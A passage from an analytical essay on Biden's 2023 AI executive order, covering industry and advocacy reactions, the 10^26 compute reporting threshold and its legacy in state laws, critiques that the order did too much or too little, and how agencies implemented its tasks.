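Some advocates also questioned the motives of the large AI companies. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source models, Platformer reported. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) quotes Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, calling parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". He meant that established firms had shaped the rules against smaller rivals.

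The charge fits some of the companies' lobbying better than the reporting duty. A rule that starts at $100 million of computation burdens the established firms and spares nearly all their rivals. It would help those firms only if the government later lowered the limit or added expensive requirements, as Horowitz's side expected it to.

### The Andreessen Horowitz letter

On November 3, Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden an open letter about the order. The signers included Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral, and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, according to the Washington Post. LeCun and the programmer John Carmack also signed. Andreessen Horowitz invested in AI startups, so it had money at stake.

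The letter called the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model "overly broad" and warned that small companies would face requirements suited to large ones. Le developed the argument in a student article for a University of Minnesota law journal, writing that startups rarely have dedicated compliance staff, so the same report costs them proportionately more. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the Washington Post that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

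The definition was broad, and no one had established how to test whether someone could "easily" modify a model for dangerous tasks. But the provisional limit determined who had to report, and it excluded almost every startup. Clark guessed that Mistral Large, a later model, cost somewhat more than $10 million to train, about a tenth of the cost of reaching 10^26 operations. The letter's argument for keeping the limit high was therefore reasonable, but it gave little support for the claim that the order already burdened small companies.

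Le also objected that the White House had listened only to leaders of large technology companies while preparing the order. This is probably an overstatement, since *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, which also criticized the order, described six months of consultation with the AI community and others. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, said more moderately that the discussion had not included smaller companies enough.

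People who worry about AI often call models "black boxes", because even their developers cannot fully explain how the models reach their answers. The letter falsely stated that recent advances had "resolved" this problem, and used the claim to argue that open models were trustworthy. *Lies and deception* (Lovely and a co-author, 2024), an article very hostile to the firm, reports that the researcher who leads Google DeepMind's work on the inner workings of models called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Casado later retracted the claim. Carmack also conceded that it was wrong and said that he had not proofread the letter. The mistake does not affect the argument about small companies, but it removes one of the letter's reasons for thinking that open models are safe.

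### A more favorable reading

Narayanan and colleagues also wanted AI to stay open, but they concluded that the order seemed to be good news on balance. They sorted the policies that might affect openness into six groups, and the order included policies from every group except licensing and liability, the one they feared most. They did not consider the registry a "deal breaker" because all existing open models fell well below 10^26 operations.

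They especially liked what they called defending attack surfaces, which means protecting what criminals might use AI to attack rather than trying to keep AI from criminals. The order told agencies to use AI to find and fix weaknesses in important software, develop ways to authenticate the government's digital content, and improve how sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers. These measures work whether the attacker's model is open or closed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does less to protect the public when the weights are open, because users can fine-tune the refusals away.

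They also welcomed the order's instructions to promote competition and its pilot program to give academic researchers computing power, though they thought the program fell far short of the publicly funded open models they wanted. They noted that the order did not exempt open or noncommercial models, and that its effects would depend largely on how agencies carried it out.

Their analysis is a more convincing account of what the order said than the letter is. The letter mainly expressed worry about what officials would do next, and neither side had much evidence about that in November 2023.

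### What happened to the threshold and to open models

During the consultation, groups including Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the Commerce Department to hear from more than national security agencies. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* urged the department to involve the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and scientific research before finishing its report or using export controls on AI models.

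Critics had feared that the process would lead to restrictions on open models, but the report the department published on July 30, 2024, favored the openness advocates. O'Brien (2024) reported in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* that the administration saw no need for restrictions for the time being. The department found too little evidence either to justify limits on open weights or to rule them out forever, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

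The Commerce Department also kept 10^26 as the threshold for models in the reporting rule it proposed that September, but the rule never took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was among the first models to pass that number. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, after Trump had cancelled the order.

The order's computing threshold has outlasted the order itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. The California law counts the developer's own later fine-tuning toward the total, which closes part of the gap that Narayanan and his co-authors identified, but it still does not cover changes by other people that take little computing. Both states reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500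 million in annual revenue, so cheaper computing alone does not subject a small company to them.

Andreessen Horowitz came to favor setting the threshold by revenue. The firm's *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* argues that small teams also build costly models, so limits based on cost or computation cannot reliably separate small developers from large ones. Revenue separates them better, but it is a worse measure of danger, since a company with few customers can still train a dangerous model.

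According to an opinion article in TheBlaze, Trump's order of June 2026 relies on classified capability tests run by the Treasury Department and the National Security Agency instead of a computing threshold. Testing addresses the complaint that computation is a poor proxy for danger, but officials can't test a model until it is far enough along. Biden's rule required companies to report earlier, while they were still planning the training.

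## The order's length and breadth

Executive Order 14110 has nearly 20,000 words and fills 111 pages, according to FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* (2023). In Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order delivered* (2024), Cameron Kerry called it the longest executive order in history. The computing threshold takes up only a few paragraphs, and most of the order has nothing to do with very large models.

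Trade associations thought such a broad order would give officials too many opportunities to regulate. Many civil-rights and labor experts thought it did too little, because it named nearly every harm AI might cause but prohibited almost none of them.

### What the 150 tasks were

*By the Numbers* (2023), a line-by-line analysis of the order by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 separate requirements and more than 50 federal bodies with the main responsibility for carrying them out. The Executive Office of the President had 25 tasks and the Commerce Department had 24. The largest single subject was hiring people with AI skills into government, with 21 requirements. Safety testing, infrastructure protection and weapons risks together accounted for 23.

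The order set a fixed deadline for 108 of the 150 tasks. According to Fortune (2023), an administration official said agencies would finish their tasks within 90 to 365 days. That was nearly right, since 94% of the deadlines fell within a year and the last came at 600 days. The other 42 tasks had no fixed deadline, and some only required agencies to "consider" or "prioritize" something, so it is hard to tell whether they have been done.

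The order gave nearly all its tasks to the government because a president has wide power over federal agencies and much less over private companies, as New York Times reporters noted in a passage quoted in HealthExec's *What they're saying about the White House's executive order on AI*. A typical provision named an official, a task and a deadline. Section 4.1(b), for example, gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan and build tools for testing whether a model's output could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Section 5.1 told the State Department to make visa appointments easier to get for AI experts. The civil-rights section required the attorney general to report to the president on the use of AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, parole and predictive policing.

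Mowshowitz spent Halloween reading the whole order. He concluded that it mostly demanded reports from within the government, followed by more reports from other officials. The only other tangible actions that seemed more than trivial to him were the changes to immigration and the safeguards on synthetic DNA. Even the DNA safeguards affected companies indirectly, through agencies that fund life-science research. Those agencies were to require funding recipients to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders.

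### The complaint that it did too much

The harshest statement from a trade association was *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, from NetChoice, whose members included Google, Amazon and Meta. The group's general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy". He also said officials could now close down any AI investment on a whim, but the order did not give them that power.

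Szabo also complained that many regulations already governed AI and that Biden should have examined how to apply them, but much of the order did that. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) lists the results, including housing guidance confirming that existing bans on discrimination cover tenant-screening software, and Labor Department guidance on how federal contractors can use AI without breaking worker-protection laws.

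Mowshowitz's description of the order as a demand for reports is a good reply to NetChoice, and it held up fairly well over the first year. The exceptions on the White House's list included a health department rule requiring transparency about predictive algorithms in certified medical-records software and a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule on algorithms that value homes, both of which bind private companies. But agencies can issue such rules only under laws Congress has passed, so both rules apply existing law to AI, which is close to what Szabo said he wanted.

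The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, was more worried about the order's pace. Tom Quaadman, who ran its technology center, said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that "short, overlapping timelines" would leave too little time to hear from affected groups. He expected this to lead to poorly informed rules and worse cooperation between agencies. He also warned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, not to treat the order as permission to do as it pleased.

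In the same statement, Quaadman praised the order's emphasis on attracting skilled workers, speeding up technical standards and coordinating agencies, Fox Business reported. He called the order a step toward the risk-based framework the Chamber wanted.

Quaadman's concern about consultation was reasonable, since ten tasks were due within about two months. Agencies did seek outside views, publishing seven requests for information or comment in the first 90 days, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). The Commerce Department later received hundreds of comments on open-weight models. It is hard to know how carefully officials could read them all with a deadline approaching.

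A third association, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), represents companies including Adobe, Apple and Google. It gave the order "top-level support" and liked the measures on immigration and on researchers' access to computing power. But its policy chief, Paul Lekas, said some requirements on private companies did not match the risks. He also objected to what he called a directive to the FTC to focus on competition in AI, which he thought would weaken American technological leadership. In fact, the order only encouraged the FTC, an independent agency, to use powers it already had.

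### Government by executive order

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to the form of the order as well as its contents. In *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, an essay in his newsletter Hardcore Software, he argued that the drafters of an executive order ask what a president can legally regulate, when they should ask what needs regulating. The public cannot follow the drafting as it can follow a bill through Congress, and no record of debate shows what a disputed definition was supposed to mean. Opponents can challenge the president's authority in court but not the wisdom of the policy.

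He also pointed out that Trump had reversed many of Barack Obama's orders on his first day in office and that Biden had then reversed many of Trump's. For a company, he wrote, this is like building something under the constant threat of a reorganization. He was right that a president can easily cancel such an order, as Trump did with this one.

Sinofsky thought the order was so long partly because its drafters made sure to mention every constituency. He expected agencies with no connection to technology to treat each mention as an invitation to interfere. To illustrate the harm this could do, he imagined officials in the 1970s limiting the speed of microprocessors to protect the jobs of people who did arithmetic, or limiting the size of databases under rules that IBM had helped to write.

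The order did not limit the size or speed of AI models, which weakens the comparison. His principle that governments should regulate known problems and leave imagined ones alone also supports much of the order, since some of the harms in its civil-rights and consumer sections were already well documented. Keegan and other reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, annotated the White House's summary with examples. In one, fewer than 1% of the predictions that crime-forecasting software made for a New Jersey police department matched a reported crime.

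Sinofsky and Mowshowitz disagreed about most of the order, but both disliked its definition of AI. The definition, which the drafters took from a 2020 law, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Sinofsky noted that this would include a 1981 spreadsheet that turned stock quotes into advice to buy or sell. Mowshowitz asked whether it covered an automatic toilet flusher. He also worried that the definition might exclude a system that sets its own objectives.

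Sinofsky's explanation is convincing. The 2020 law promoted AI research, and a loose definition does little harm when the government is deciding what to fund, but it can do more when agencies are deciding what to restrict. The damage was limited because the order's reporting duty had its own, narrower definition.

### The complaint that it did too little

Digital-rights and consumer groups mostly welcomed the order, but several doubted that it would change much. Wilkins (2023) reported for the progressive news site Common Dreams that Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future called it "a positive step" but saw a "gaping hole" where it should have restricted police use of AI. She named predictive policing, pretrial risk assessments and facial recognition among the most harmful uses of AI. The order called for a study and best practices on these subjects, but she wanted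 real limits.

Her criticism was largely fair, although one of the order's less noticed tasks produced some limits. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued rules for the government's own use of AI. Sorelle Friedler explained in Brookings' collection that the rules presumed that AI used for "identifying criminal suspects" affected people's rights. An agency using such a system had to test it in realistic conditions, then look for and reduce disparities between demographic groups. But agencies could get waivers, and the rules covered only federal agencies, while most American police officers work for cities, counties and states.

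Opinion was more divided on workers. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, praised the order as "pioneering" and said it reaffirmed the administration's commitment to workers (AFL-CIO, 2023). Several law professors were less impressed. *Seven Reactions to Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, by Newman, Dubal and colleagues, collects their separate verdicts for the Law and Political Economy Project, a network of left-leaning scholars. John Mark Newman noted approvingly that the order mentioned workers well over a dozen times and supported collective bargaining. But he thought it left open the more basic question of whether AI companies may copy people's creative work without paying for it.

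Veena Dubal wrote that the order did little more than acknowledge the harms to workers and ask for guidelines. She wrote that the share of large American companies using digital tools to monitor employees had doubled since before the pandemic, from about 30% to about 60%, and she wanted the government to ban some of these tools. Ifeoma Ajunwa wanted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to audit automated hiring systems, and objected that the order gave no role to the commission or the National Labor Relations Board. Both are independent agencies, which may explain the omission, but the order could have encouraged them to act, as it did the FTC.

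Stanford's count partly supports Dubal. The order set deadlines for 90% of the tasks in its safety section but only half of those in its sections on workers and privacy. The same group had earlier found that agencies were considerably more likely to carry out tasks with deadlines, or at least to leave public evidence of doing so. The Labor Department published principles and best practices for employers in 2024, but these were the kind of voluntary advice Dubal had called inadequate.

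Elettra Bietti, another contributor, came closest to defending the order's sprawl. She granted that critics could call it a patchwork without a coherent vision, and that it favored both industry self-regulation and strong government action. But she thought trying many approaches at once could make sense while nobody knew how the technology would affect society.

The order's treatment of market power drew opposing criticisms. SIIA had complained that it pushed the FTC too far toward competition policy. On December 4, 2023, 11 groups led by the Tech Oversight Project wrote to Lael Brainard, who chaired the White House Competition Council, that the order did not go far enough (Tech Oversight, 2023). They welcomed the call for the FTC to act, but noted that five big technology companies had bought 73 AI startups by May 2023. Microsoft had also invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon in Anthropic.

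The groups asked for public investment in AI infrastructure and support for open-source software. They also asked the administration to consider stronger tools, including structural separation, which bars a company that controls an essential service from competing with the businesses that depend on it.

Salomé Viljoen saw the same problem in one of the order's most popular measures, the pilot program giving academic researchers access to computing power. She liked its aim of supporting research outside industry. But the government did not plan to build and own the computers, so she expected it to rent capacity from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, even though the program was meant to make researchers less dependent on them. The three companies together held 65% of the cloud market.

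### What supporters wanted next

Many of the groups that praised the order also asked Congress for a law. In *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023), The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said that comprehensive legislation was still needed. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the order "a vital step" but no substitute for new regulations and legislation.

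Those who called for legislation wanted different things from it. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, asked for data-privacy legislation, Axios reported. Adobe wanted a bill to stop people from using AI to impersonate artists. Representative Yvette Clarke, whose bill had influenced the order's civil-rights language, wanted Congress to write the safeguards against bias and disinformation into law. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wanted Congress to give the science agencies enough money for the work Biden had assigned them.

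### Whether agencies would deliver

Supporters and skeptics both worried about how the government would carry out the order, a concern that Lofgren's request touched on. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office and strongly supported the order, told FedScoop that "implementation is going to be hard." Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, expected the government to miss deadlines. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation pointed out that some of the standards Biden wanted, such as those for red-teaming and detecting AI-generated content, still depended on unfinished research.

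Narayanan and colleagues saw "a real danger that it turns into a giant mess". They were thinking of a 2020 order in which Trump told agencies to publish inventories of how they used AI, a much easier job than most of Biden's tasks. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) found that roughly half or more of the agencies had filed no inventory. The researchers could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements in that order, an earlier one and a 2020 law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found continuing gaps six weeks after Biden signed his order. It told 15 agencies to improve their inventories, according to GRSM's *Navigating the AI Frontier*.

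Agencies did much better this time. On the order's first anniversary, the White House said that agencies had completed on schedule every task due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". That total fits Stanford's count of the deadlines. Courtney Radsch, writing for Brookings, credited agencies with completing all 150 requirements, but the White House had claimed only those due by then.

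Outside researchers confirmed most, but not all, of the tasks that the White House reported complete. The White House said agencies had finished all 21 tasks due within 90 days. Stanford researchers found public proof that 11 were complete and evidence of progress on another eight, but could not confirm the remaining two. At 180 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed 49 of the 69 tasks that the White House called complete.

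Some tasks may have been completed without public confirmation. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, had good reason to keep its assessments of weaknesses in critical infrastructure private. Other gaps were harder to excuse. The White House's own summary was the only public evidence of a new AI working group at the Transportation Department.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 management and hiring tasks due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. Unlike the Stanford team, GAO could inspect internal documents. But the agency responsible for one of the tasks, a framework for approving new cloud technologies, did not issue the final version until June 27, so at least some of the work that GAO counted as complete seems to have been late.

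The Stanford team last updated its assessments in June 2024, so there is no comparable public check of the tasks due that summer and autumn. Agencies probably completed most of the first year's work roughly on time, and the White House was probably somewhat generous in giving them a perfect score.

The order's length may have helped. Stanford's researchers credited part of the improvement to clearer tasks, with named officials and dates, and it takes many pages to specify these for 150 tasks. They also thought that public tracking and pressure from Congress had made agencies more diligent.

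The AI inventories showed that an agency could complete a task on time without changing anything. The Justice Department's 2023 inventory listed only four uses of AI and omitted facial recognition, although GAO had found that the department used it extensively. Friedler hoped that the new OMB rules would produce fuller reporting. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply, seven weeks before Trump cancelled the order.
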